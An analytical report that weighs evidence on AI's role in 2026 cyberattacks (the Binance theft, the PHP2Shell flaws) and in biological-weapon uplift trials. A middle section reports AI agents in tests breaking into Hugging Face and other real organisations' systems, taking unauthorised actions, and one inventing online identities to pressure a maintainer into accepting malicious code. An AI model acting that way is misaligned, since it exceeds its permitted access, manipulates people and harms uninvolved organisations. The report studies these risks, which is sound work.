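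Binance paid for the losses itself. It finished replacing customers' assets on 13 November, and on 26 November it lifted the last suspension of withdrawals caused by the attack, according to Coin Insider's *Binance Co-CEO Apologizes for $6.3 Billion Hack but Gives No Timeline*. Some customers therefore waited four weeks to withdraw. Binance's co-chief executive, Richard Teng, said in an interview that law enforcement agencies and cryptocurrency issuers had frozen between $2.7 billion and $3 billion of the stolen assets by early December, according to a summary in Financial Watch's *Binance CEO Teng Apologises for $6.3 Billion October Hack* (2026). If Binance recovers $2.85 billion, the figure in its own report, the net loss will be about $3.5 billion.

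The wider financial effects were small. The Block's *Binance* (2026) puts the loss at about 4.4% of the exchange's reserves. Bitcoin fell 3.5% in the four hours after the attack and was down 5.9% a week later, but American shares fell 4.7% that week, so the theft explains little of the decline.

### Whether AI mattered at Binance

The day after the theft, several analysts told The National that they saw no sign of AI in it (*Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn*, 2026). Binance had not yet disclosed its internal tool's role. When it did, it did not specify what the tool was or how the attackers used it to take over the two computers, according to Head Topics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews*.

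Without that information, nobody outside the investigation can say how much AI contributed. The tool may only have had permission to run commands on colleagues' computers, in which case an ordinary administration program with the same permissions would have worked just as well. But if the tool found a route to those computers or wrote the code to take them over, it did work that the attackers would otherwise have had to do themselves.

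Ori Segal, the chief executive of the security firm Cybore, thinks the only new element was the use of the victim's own AI. UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack* summarises his view that the infected installer, the fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and the overly broad permissions required no language model. Michael Barnhart of the security firm DTEX told iTnews that experts and officials had warned for years about North Korean hackers conducting fake job interviews. Rafe Pilling of the security firm Sophos said early reports of the break-in matched North Korean hackers' usual methods, according to The Straits Times' *North Korean hackers linked to crypto thefts among world's best, experts say*. NDTV Profit's *Binance After The $6.3 Billion Hack* quotes Teng blaming "a human element".

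Nick Carlsen of TRM Labs disagrees, saying that TraderTraitor's novel techniques suggest it makes ample use of AI in its recent hacks, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea's hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills* (2026). The group may have only about a dozen members, so labour-saving tools could make a big difference to it. Landymore (2026) also raises the possibility, in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, that the attackers used AI to make the personal photos and videos they used to win the job-seeking engineer's trust. Binance called this deception more advanced than any it had seen, but did not say that AI had produced the material.

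Segal's argument is stronger on present evidence. Carlsen inferred the use of AI from the group's general methods, whereas Segal could examine each step of this attack. The FBI also blames TraderTraitor for the Bybit theft, which came more than a year before Mythos Preview, so the group could evidently steal enormous sums without the 2026 models. It took four times as much from Binance, but that may be due more to how much money Binance kept in wallets connected to the internet than to any new ability.

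AI could still have helped by letting the group try more often. Binance says it stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. If the theft was the only success, the attackers succeeded once in 58 attempts. A comparable count for earlier years would show whether attempts had become more frequent, but not whether AI was the reason.

### AI agents that broke in during tests

On 10 and 11 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data and was not the target of the exercises. Sharma reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one system and saw some private information. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated and found that about 700 agents had taken part in the activity involving Hugging Face. OpenAI later called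 the episode a "warning shot".

Anthropic then looked through 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to the working systems of three organisations. It later found a fourth, from January 2026, but nothing of similar severity in a wider search of about 481 million transcripts. Meta and Google have also disclosed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

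In the British tests where agents acted against real people and organisations, the agents took 19 unauthorised actions, in 10 of the 122 runs. In one case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code.

These incidents provide some of the evidence that simulated networks can't, because the agents broke into working systems whose owners did not know about the test. They show that some AI agents can do this without a person guiding each step, but not what the same agents could do for someone who wanted to cause a disaster. The agents were trying to complete an exercise, so they had no reason to encrypt a hospital's files, demand a ransom or spread to as many computers as possible. The companies had also reduced the usual safeguards in some of the tests.

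The incidents make it more plausible that a group could lose control of its agents, as Paul Nakasone worries, though a purely accidental disruption would not count as an attack here.

### How the cases measure up

None of the known cases passes both the test of size and the test of dependence on AI.

| Case | Reported scale | On the scale of the worst past attacks? | Dependent on AI for its scale or speed? |
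|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored campaign, 2025 | About 30 targets, a few breached | No | Probably, if Anthropic's account is right |
| Mexican government, December 2025 to January 2026 | Six bodies breached | No | Possibly |
| FortiGate devices, early 2026 | More than 600 devices in over 55 countries | No | Probably |
| Operation in Anthropic's September 2026 report | More than 20 organisations | No | Possibly |
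| CyberCartel in Latin America, 2026 | More than 400 targets, number breached unknown | No sign of it | Probably |
| South Korean financial firms, autumn 2026 | 16 targets, at least 25,000 people's data exposed at one bank | No | Unknown |
| China-linked campaign, October 2026 | More than 200 targets, nine confirmed breaches | No | Probably |
| Binance, October 2026 | $6.34 billion stolen | Close in money, but no | Not shown |
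| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Dozens of servers | No, and not deliberate | Yes |
| Test incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google | Four at Anthropic | No, and not deliberate | Yes |

Only the Binance theft is comparable in size to WannaCry and NotPetya. The sum stolen was larger than the $1 billion to $4 billion that Halstead and Righetti estimate for WannaCry, and nearly two thirds of NotPetya's cost. But WannaCry qualified as world-shaking because it disrupted hospitals, and a cryptocurrency exchange is not an essential service in the same sense. NotPetya's costs fell on several hundred companies and the businesses that depended on them, while a single company paid for the Binance theft without outside help. Someone who considered only the sum and set the threshold at $5 billion could reasonably call the theft world-shaking. It would still fail the test of dependence on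 AI unless Binance or its investigators show that the AI tool was indispensable.

The known damage was modest in the attacks carried out mostly by AI. CyberCartel's agents targeted hundreds of institutions and left behind a database of a few thousand records, and the China-linked group had nine confirmed successes. The costliest attack depended mainly on months of deception by people. So far, AI has increased the number of organisations attackers can target more than it has increased the damage from their most successful attack.

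The counts of targets are weak evidence of how fast AI-assisted attacks are growing, because they come from different observers who define a target differently. They rose from about 30 in 2025 to more than 200 and then more than 400 in October 2026. The pace of the October campaign is stronger evidence, since the group attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days. That is about 18 new ones a day, which would be hard for a small team to do by hand.

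### What incident reports can show

Many victims do not disclose attacks. Straiker did not name the Latin American banks, and in the China-linked campaign, nobody has said publicly what happened to the roughly 190 targets without a confirmed breach. Some may have kept the attackers out, while others may not have noticed them or may have chosen not to say. Employees may also hide an attack from their employer. Segal points out that an employee tricked by a fake job interview can't report it without admitting to job-hunting on a work computer, and he advises companies to promise in advance not to punish such reports.

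This silence hides small and medium-sized attacks much better than very large ones. A bank can keep quiet about a few hundred stolen passwords, but hospitals in several countries cannot cancel operations without people finding out. The public record therefore probably understates how often attackers use AI, but it is unlikely to have missed another attack on the scale of WannaCry. It could still miss an intruder who is already inside important systems and has not yet done any damage.

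An AI company can observe only the use of its own models. Anthropic cancelled the credential CyberCartel was using to access Claude, but it could not see how the group was using Grok and Kimi. If attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company can see how they use it. For this reason, the best-documented cases involve closed American models, and the least is known about attacks using the open-weight models that worried Altman.

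Adding up published incidents may also count some attacks twice, because investigators may use different names for the same attack. Trend Micro reported that the groups behind the Mexican and Brazilian campaigns had adopted AI agents independently. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tracks what appear to be the same two campaigns under other names and found that they relayed traffic through some of the same computers.

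Most of the investigators also sell protection. Straiker's chief executive, Ankur Shah, said attack technology was far ahead of defence and that companies were not ready. Straiker sells defences, so he has a commercial interest in saying this whether or not it is true. The security company CrowdStrike reported that attackers who used AI increased their operations by 89% in 2025, according to Security Boulevard. A figure like that can rise because groups that were already active start using AI, even if the total number of attacks stays the same.

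Binance also has an interest, because it looks less careless if its attackers were exceptionally sophisticated. According to NDTV Profit, Teng argued that no company was safe if Binance could be robbed after investing so heavily. But Binance had little to gain from revealing that its own AI tool had helped the thieves, so that part of its report is easier to believe.

It is hard to tell how much AI contributed to a break-in, mainly because nobody can observe the same attack without AI. The closest substitute is to compare a group's attacks before and after it adopted AI. CyberCartel is a promising case because it switched from manual work to AI agents, and Straiker says its attacks became dramatically faster and more efficient. To test that claim, other researchers would need to know how many institutions the group attacked, and how many it broke into, in a typical month before the switch.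 Straiker has not published those figures.

A record of the attackers' instructions to Binance's internal AI tool, and of the tool's actions in response, would do much to settle the dispute. Three outside security firms are reviewing the exchange's systems, but by early December Binance had not said when they would finish.

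## The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that most websites depend on, disclosed two flaws that could give attackers the same way into a large part of the web. In most of the year's break-ins, attackers had to find a separate way into each victim's systems. Researchers had used AI to turn an old weakness in PHP into working exploits. This is the year's best-documented case of AI exposing much of the internet at once, although the damage confirmed by early December was small.

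### What the flaws allowed

Web servers often assemble a page when someone opens it, for instance by looking up the visitor's account. PHP programs do this on sites that run WordPress, Drupal or MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. The survey company W3Techs estimates that 69.3% of all websites use PHP, according to IT Brew's *Massive PHP flaw highlights cybersecurity challenges in the AI era*. Jamieson O'Reilly of the security firm Dvuln told Information Age that many network devices also use PHP for the pages where administrators change settings.

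Both flaws, which researchers named PHP2Shell, involve how PHP handles memory. According to the PHP project's *News Archive* (2026), the first can occur when PHP runs out of memory while preparing a request and then treats half-finished data as complete. The second occurs when data from one request remains and affects a later one. Either could let an attacker run commands on the server without a password. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part, But its Just the Start*, Google's security company Wiz also showed that an attacker could copy passwords and access keys from a server's memory without running any commands.

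The flaws were in PHP itself, so updating WordPress or a site's own code did not remove them. They had been present since PHP 5.4, released in 2012.

### How an old weakness became usable

Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi, writes that people had raised the possibility of such attacks as early as 2004 but could not make one work. In 2024 a developer fixing other problems in PHP noticed signs of the first flaw. @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題*, which draws on the PHP project's account, explains that the developers left it unfixed because nobody had found a practical way to attack, every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other software, and they could not agree on one.

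The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, later called the delay "a structural failure", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI helped expose critical flaws in the code powering most websites*. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security snafu* reports that the foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors.

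The security firm Calif began an audit of PHP on 30 July 2026. On 11 August its researcher Ryan Austin reported that attackers could use the weakness noticed in 2024 to run commands on a server. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. Wiz found another method of attack on 24 August, and OpenAI found one more in September.

Austin had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and could take over some servers in seconds and more complicated ones in several hours, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Discovers Critical Security Flaw Affecting Technology Behind 70% Of All Websites* (2026), which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. Calif was working under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme for defenders. Wiz also used Sol, along with its own tool and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk*.

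The researchers did much more than ask a model to find a flaw. In ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, the security consultant Daniel Card says a person decided where to look. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* quotes Austin's caution that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts". It also quotes Wiz's Sagi Tzadik, who told WIRED that no attacker could have used the weakness before, "at least, not a human one". Dave Lee reports in *PHP vulnerabilities* that, according to Wiz, one of its researchers did in a week what would have taken a world-class team months.

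Wiz sells security products and could only guess how long the work would have taken without AI. But the flaw's history supports the general claim, since PHP's own developers had known of the weakness for two years without seeing how to exploit it. The case also fits the tests of Mythos Preview, which showed the biggest advance in turning known flaws into exploits. Software projects now have reason to re-examine bugs they set aside because an attack looked too difficult.

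### The leak and the shutdowns

The maintainers spent ten weeks on a fix that changed nearly 200 files, and planned to release it on 22 October. Someone outside the group may have known about the flaws before then. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, reported that on 17 October an attacker using an anonymised address tried PHP2Shell on one of the decoy systems Amazon runs to observe attackers. Amazon could not say how the attacker had learned of the flaws.

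On 20 October the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online with an exaggerated severity score, and the maintainers brought the release forward by a day. Calif then accidentally published a video of its exploit. On the morning of 21 October the security firm Chainguard released repaired software about six hours before the official patch, which gave attackers a chance to study the changes before most owners could install them.

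Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites, counted thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement. The number rose to tens of thousands within 45 minutes after the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and millions by the next day, according to UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking* (2026).

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to update at once or go offline until they could. A minister told parliament that 32 British government services had gone offline, mostly as a precaution. The Metropolitan Police and Dutch government services also took websites down, and parts of Wikipedia went offline. Australia's cyber agency took down its site, which carried its advice about the flaws.

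Owners had good reasons to close their websites. A few hours offline usually costs less than losing control of the server, and many owners could not install the patch themselves. Those who rented space on a shared server had to wait for the hosting company. Tom's Hardware reports that nearly 73% of PHP installations ran versions that the project no longer supported. However, some suppliers repair old versions themselves, and the maintainers issued limited fixes for three of them.

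The day after the flaws were disclosed, Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen no successful break-in, even though banks in Japan had gone offline. The BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, had found the flaws harder to exploit than expected.

Some reports made the shutdowns and attempts sound like successful attacks. Business Today's *eMudhra, PHP security scare* refers to a "global outage linked to the vulnerabilities", which could easily suggest that attackers caused it. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* describes an exploit that "ravages servers". Part of the confusion comes from the word "exploited", which security companies often use for attempts as well as successes. Amazon said PHP2Shell was being "broadly exploited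 in the wild" when nobody had publicly confirmed a victim.

### Four numbers that are easy to confuse

| What people counted | Figure |
|---|---|
| Websites that use PHP | 69.3% of all websites |
| Systems that may have been exposed | 5.1 million servers running PHP (VirusTotal), or 34.4 million vulnerable installations on 23 October (Censys) |
| Attempted attacks | Millions by 22 October (Cloudflare) |
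| Confirmed breaches | 25 machines in the largest known case, and few others |

The two estimates of exposure differ almost sevenfold because they measure different things. Origo's *Milliónyi weboldalt érinthet a veszély* (2026), which gives the VirusTotal count, points out that a server running PHP isn't necessarily vulnerable. Censys tried to count vulnerable installations, according to Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil*. But an outside scan does not reliably show whether a server has the patch. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 told ITPro that version numbers proved unreliable and that some servers did not show one.

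The number of attempts is an even worse guide to damage, because one attacker can try thousands of addresses, or the same address thousands of times. A working attack also depends on how the target's build of PHP arranges its memory, and trying to find this out remotely is likely to crash the process. Beek said many of the exploits in circulation clearly came from people who had used AI but lacked the expertise to make them work. So AI helped experts build a very powerful exploit, but many less skilled people got useless ones from it. Criminals' posts on hacking forums had shown a similar difference between experts and novices.

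The first public proof that attackers could succeed came from three decoy servers set up by the researcher Adel Karimi, who deliberately made conditions favourable to attackers. On 24 October, attackers ran commands on these servers 35 times. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, named no victims when it added both flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 26 October, a date given in Head Topics' *AI Accelerates PHP2Shell Exploit Discovery and Defense*.

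### The confirmed damage

The security company Dream found the first known victims. On 23 and 24 October, a group that Dream suspects of working for the Chinese state broke into 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls and one firewall management server in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Actor Compromises US Government Network Via Chained PHP2Shell* reports that the attackers combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw disclosed in May and could take full control of a firewall in under 15 minutes. Palo Alto's research group, Unit 42, confirmed the findings.

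The attackers had scanned about 19,000 firewalls and picked 240 that looked vulnerable, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers breached 25 servers, including U.S. government-linked systems*. The 25 breaches amount to about one in ten of those picked. Inside a network linked to the US government, the attackers stole an account password and a list of users. They also tried to guess employees' passwords, but it is unclear whether any guess worked.

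The attackers got past the obstacle that had stopped so many others by choosing a mass-produced target. Copies of the same version of a firewall's software are nearly identical, while websites vary much more. The attackers could therefore work out the software's memory layout in a laboratory, and they did this for nine versions. If they started from the leak or the patch, they did it within about three days. They may instead have known about the flaws earlier, which the attempt on 17 October makes a little more plausible.

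Dream found Claude Code, DeepSeek and Kimi among the attackers' tools, but AI's exact role in the break-ins is unclear. The break-ins would have depended on AI in one sense even if the attackers had used none, because researchers had needed it to show that the weakness was exploitable.

The known damage had barely changed a month later. ITPro's mid-November review found only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly through Palo Alto firewalls whose control pages were open to the internet. When Palo Alto fixed the Linux flaw on 25 November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Palo Alto Fixes Fragnesia Kernel Bug Chained With PHP2Shell in Firewall Attacks* still gave the October count of 25 machines.

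The true number of victims is probably higher. Someone who only copied a server's memory may have left no trace, and criminals often use or sell stolen passwords weeks later. O'Reilly also said that victims usually confirm a break-in only after a long investigation. These reasons apply better to quiet theft than to destruction, which people would have noticed.

Another web flaw, React2Shell, led to far more confirmed break-ins that autumn but got much less publicity. It had been disclosed the previous December, and thieves using AI exploited it to get into more than 19,000 servers in ten days in November, according to TechRadar's *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers*.

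### What else went wrong in "Black October"

The PHP flaws became the best-known part of what security specialists called Black October. According to Business Today's *From compromised certificates to malicious software*, one social media post listed more than 25 incidents. Aaj Tak's *Black October* notes that there is no evidence of a single campaign behind them.

AI's role is well documented in the discovery of the PHP flaws and in some of the attacks on banks in Latin America, but much less clear in several other cases. On 17 October a researcher reported weak cryptographic keys at eMudhra, an Indian company that issued certificates browsers use to check a website's identity. The company traced the keys to a technical error in April 2025. Someone could have used the keys to impersonate websites, but eMudhra reported no breach. Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft blocked its certificates,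 and it gave up that part of its business.

On 21 October attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM, a tool that connects software to AI models. The malicious version collected passwords and access keys from the computers of people who installed it. An attack on an AI tool isn't evidence that the attackers used AI. At the software-hosting company Zeabur, an intruder read more than 3.2 million records of customers' settings. The intruder used administrator credentials that the company had stored unencrypted and failed to replace after an earlier incident. In Denmark, someone used a small company's legitimate access to the population register to take data on 8.8 million people. An anonymous hacker attributed the breach to a former employee's leaked password, but nobody has confirmed this.

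Stolen or badly stored passwords caused such losses long before AI agents existed. Counting all of these incidents as AI attacks would overstate AI's effect that month, but the timing did matter, because defenders had to deal with several emergencies at once.

### Whether the flaws will run out

The number of newly reported flaws has risen steeply. Some of the largest technology companies and open-source projects now typically report about 600 serious vulnerabilities a month, up from a couple of dozen a few years ago, according to an Epoch AI count cited by Mother Jones. According to Blaze Media's *A huge vulnerability has put most of the internet's websites open to attack* (2026), the researcher Jerry Gamblin calculated that the first 100,000 entries in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities took 18 and a half years to accumulate, while 100,000 were added in 322 days in 2026. That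 comparison exaggerates AI's effect, because the earlier period began in 1999, when far fewer people were looking for flaws in far less software.

More reports do not automatically mean more danger. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, says in an interview published as Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026) that attackers have historically used only 5% or 6% of vulnerabilities and that he sees no sign of this share rising. If the share stays the same while the total grows, attackers will use more flaws. More reassuringly, Mosk's study of organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found that the share fell as disclosures rose. Daniel worries more about how quickly attackers now turn a flaw into a ready-made tool.

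Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, expects that over the next two years AI will find flaws faster than security staff can respond. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, wrote the day after the PHP disclosure that things would get "a lot worse before they get better" and that defenders had to hold on for about 18 months. Business Today's *Things will “get a lot worse”* reports that he also shared again that week his August warning of a "vulnerability tsunami" that would leave too little time to patch critical infrastructure. Altman said he no longer thought people could fix every bug.

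Jake Williams of the firm Hunter Strategy agreed that more long-lived flaws would surface, but told WIRED that "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit". Clinton's long-term view is similar. He expects cheap AI tools to find flaws before programmers release their code, and calls a future without vulnerabilities "vulnzero". Daniel also expects new software to have fewer flaws, and compares the present period to a forest fire that burns out old growth. They disagree mainly about how bad the next year or two will be.

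Prince and Clinton work for companies that sell AI or security services. Sundararajan warns that AI companies could profit from both attack and defence, and other critics accused them of making the threat worse before defences were ready. Clinton, however, had told security chiefs to ask their boards for money for "the basics", not AI.

Williams is probably right about old code that many people have examined with the new models, though PHP shows that one round of repairs is not enough. In November the security firm Depthfirst used AI to find another serious PHP flaw, phpAfterShell. The maintainers patched it, and there was no evidence of attacks. The flaw involved a feature they had already suggested turning off in October, so it suggests that researchers were removing flaws from a known weak spot more than it suggests that PHP's flaws are endless.

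But even if researchers ran out of flaws to find in the latest version of PHP, servers running old versions would still have them. About 7.7% of PHP sites were on version 5, whose support ended in 2018. Prince's and Clinton's warnings could remain relevant to the owners of those sites long after new flaws become hard to find.

There are also too few people to process the reports. Between July and the autumn, the PHP project published 15 vulnerabilities and handled more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI tools helped check the reports, but people still had to judge them and decide on fixes.

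### How close it came to a world-shaking attack

The confirmed attacks fall far short of the threshold. The known PHP attackers broke into 25 machines, a tiny fraction of WannaCry's total, and seem to have wanted information. The shutdowns affected public services in several countries, but the systems' owners chose them and could reverse them, usually within hours or days.

The outcome could have been much worse. By 23 October the security firm VulnCheck had combined the two flaws into an exploit that got past one of the main protections for a server's memory. If a hostile group had built an equally effective exploit in August, it would have had weeks to adapt it to the most common versions of PHP before any patch existed. It could then have wiped servers in many countries, and their owners would have had to rebuild them from backups instead of switching them back on. The firewall example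 suggests that a capable group could have prepared such an attack, at least against nearly identical systems.

Even then, success was far from certain. Web servers differ from one another more than the Windows computers that the 2017 worms infected did, and an attacker who took over a PHP program would often have needed a second flaw to control the whole machine. Many important systems, such as hospital equipment and power stations, do not depend on a public website.

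Lee called the episode the defenders' biggest victory so far in the age of AI hacking. That seems fair for the discovery and the repair, but less so for the chaotic release. Defenders also cannot count on being first every time. They had a ten-week head start here because Calif, OpenAI and Wiz looked at an old weakness before an attacker with similar tools did, or at least before one used it on a large scale.

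## Whether AI helps people make biological weapons

Biological attacks are too rare for anyone to check Altman's warning about pathogens by counting them, the way security companies could count attacks on PHP within hours. The evidence comes mostly from exams that researchers give AI models and from experiments in which volunteers do harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones.

The warning combines three claims: that AI models can correctly answer questions about the relevant biology, that they can help untrained people do laboratory work, and that terrorists could therefore create a new pathogen. An exam tests only the first claim. Testing the second takes an experiment with people to measure uplift, which is how much better they do a task with AI than with other means such as a search engine. A volunteer's success in a well-stocked laboratory wouldn't establish the third, because a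 terrorist group would have to work in secret.

### What the models know

The best-known exam is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofit SecureBio and its partners released in April 2025. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong and asks for the most likely cause. Its creators wanted practical questions that people could not answer with a search engine, according to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. METR (2026) reports that o3 outscored 94% of the virologists.

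A year later Mythos Preview scored 57.4%, according to *Section 2*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's own report on the model. In May 2026 *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in the Hindustan Times, reported that the latest models scored 55% to 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists.

These scores are strong evidence of knowledge but weak evidence of anything more. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says it measures risk-relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. A successor, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, covers pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use as weapons. It is more relevant to the risk of biological weapons, but it still tests knowledge of laboratory methods.

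### Trials on paper and on computers

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could use AI models to do biology tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months. Another 47, who could program and had a scientific or technical background, did computer tasks that took up to 13 hours. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

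The multiplier is less impressive because the underlying scores were low. thinkingaides, in *Novice Uplift?*, points out that novices got about 5% of answers right without AI and 17% with it. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28%, far less than the latest models scored alone. Those models were newer than some that the novices used, but Zhang and colleagues also found that AI alone often did better than novices working with it, so the novices failed to benefit from much of what the models knew.

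Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a 2025 Anthropic trial that came closer to testing an attack. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans. In groups that small, one or two unusually able people can shift the average a lot. Of seven AI companies, the institute listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

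In a later Anthropic trial, biologists with doctorates who used Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task as those who had only the internet. For Mythos Preview, the graders also counted critical failures in each written protocol. According to hugobowne, biologists averaged 4.3 failures with that model, 5.6 with Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5, so a difference of one failure may be chance. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In a separate trial about catastrophic scenarios, the graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

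The newest exercise, with Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, included a scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. According to Anthropic's results, quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submitted work without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 experts in the bacteriophage scenario said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. But no report, with this model or any earlier one, had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and doing calculations, but poor at judging which ideas were new or which technical details mattered.

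### The laboratory trial

The nonprofit Active Site ran the largest trial of hands-on work, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone through 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

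The tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. Participants received goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which ones came from AI users.

| Trial | Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, novices | Correct answers on computer-based tasks | About 17% | About 5% |
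| Active Site, novices | Completed all three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Active Site, novices | Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The main result, in the second row, is weaker evidence against uplift than it looks. Only nine people completed the core tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because the tasks proved much harder than they expected, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

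Other measures favoured AI slightly. AI users grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. So the models of mid-2025 probably gave beginners only a modest advantage.

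The trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as steps in one project.

### Why high scores did not turn into laboratory success

Experts write the exam questions, so each question already contains the relevant details in the right technical terms. A beginner may not know which details matter or recognise a wrong answer. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Participants who used AI more were no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to show in a video than to describe in text.

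Many biologists would attribute most of the failures to a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only by practice. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found another cause after reviewing the trial's chat records and laboratory notebooks with a colleague. One task required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA and then join them. The original analysis counted 56 AI users who had requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them succeeded, which made the manual work look like the main obstacle.

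The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right pieces with the right method, so the success rate for the handwork could be as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). It may be lower for beginners in general, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, many participants had made mistakes on a problem that a computer can solve, before the difficult handwork began.

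This matters because AI companies can correct bad advice much faster than beginners can develop manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly worded questions better. These improvements are a good reason to expect a larger effect now, but the evidence comes from examining the models' answers, which a person would still have to carry out.

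Newer models also still have trouble interpreting routine laboratory data. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which describes a test of 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol but was still not reliably helpful. By early December nobody had published a repeat of the Active Site trial with 2026 models, so it is still unknown how much those models help beginners do lab work.

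Even a large increase in novices' lab success would not raise the risk of an attack by as much. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters how their estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak would change if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They thought it would about double.

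### What held back earlier attackers

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo had a lot of money, its own buildings and members with scientific training. It attempted several biological attacks in the early 1990s, and none is known to have killed anyone. Its deadliest attack, on the Tokyo underground in 1995, used a chemical weapon. Its scientists could read the published literature, so a lack of information does not explain the failures. They could not turn what they read into an effective weapon, and they misjudged what they had made. A good AI adviser might have caught some of their errors, but it could not have done the laboratory work for them.

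The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a US Army scientist who had worked on anthrax for decades. He died before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the material came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had long practice and legitimate access to a secure laboratory, neither of which an AI model can supply.

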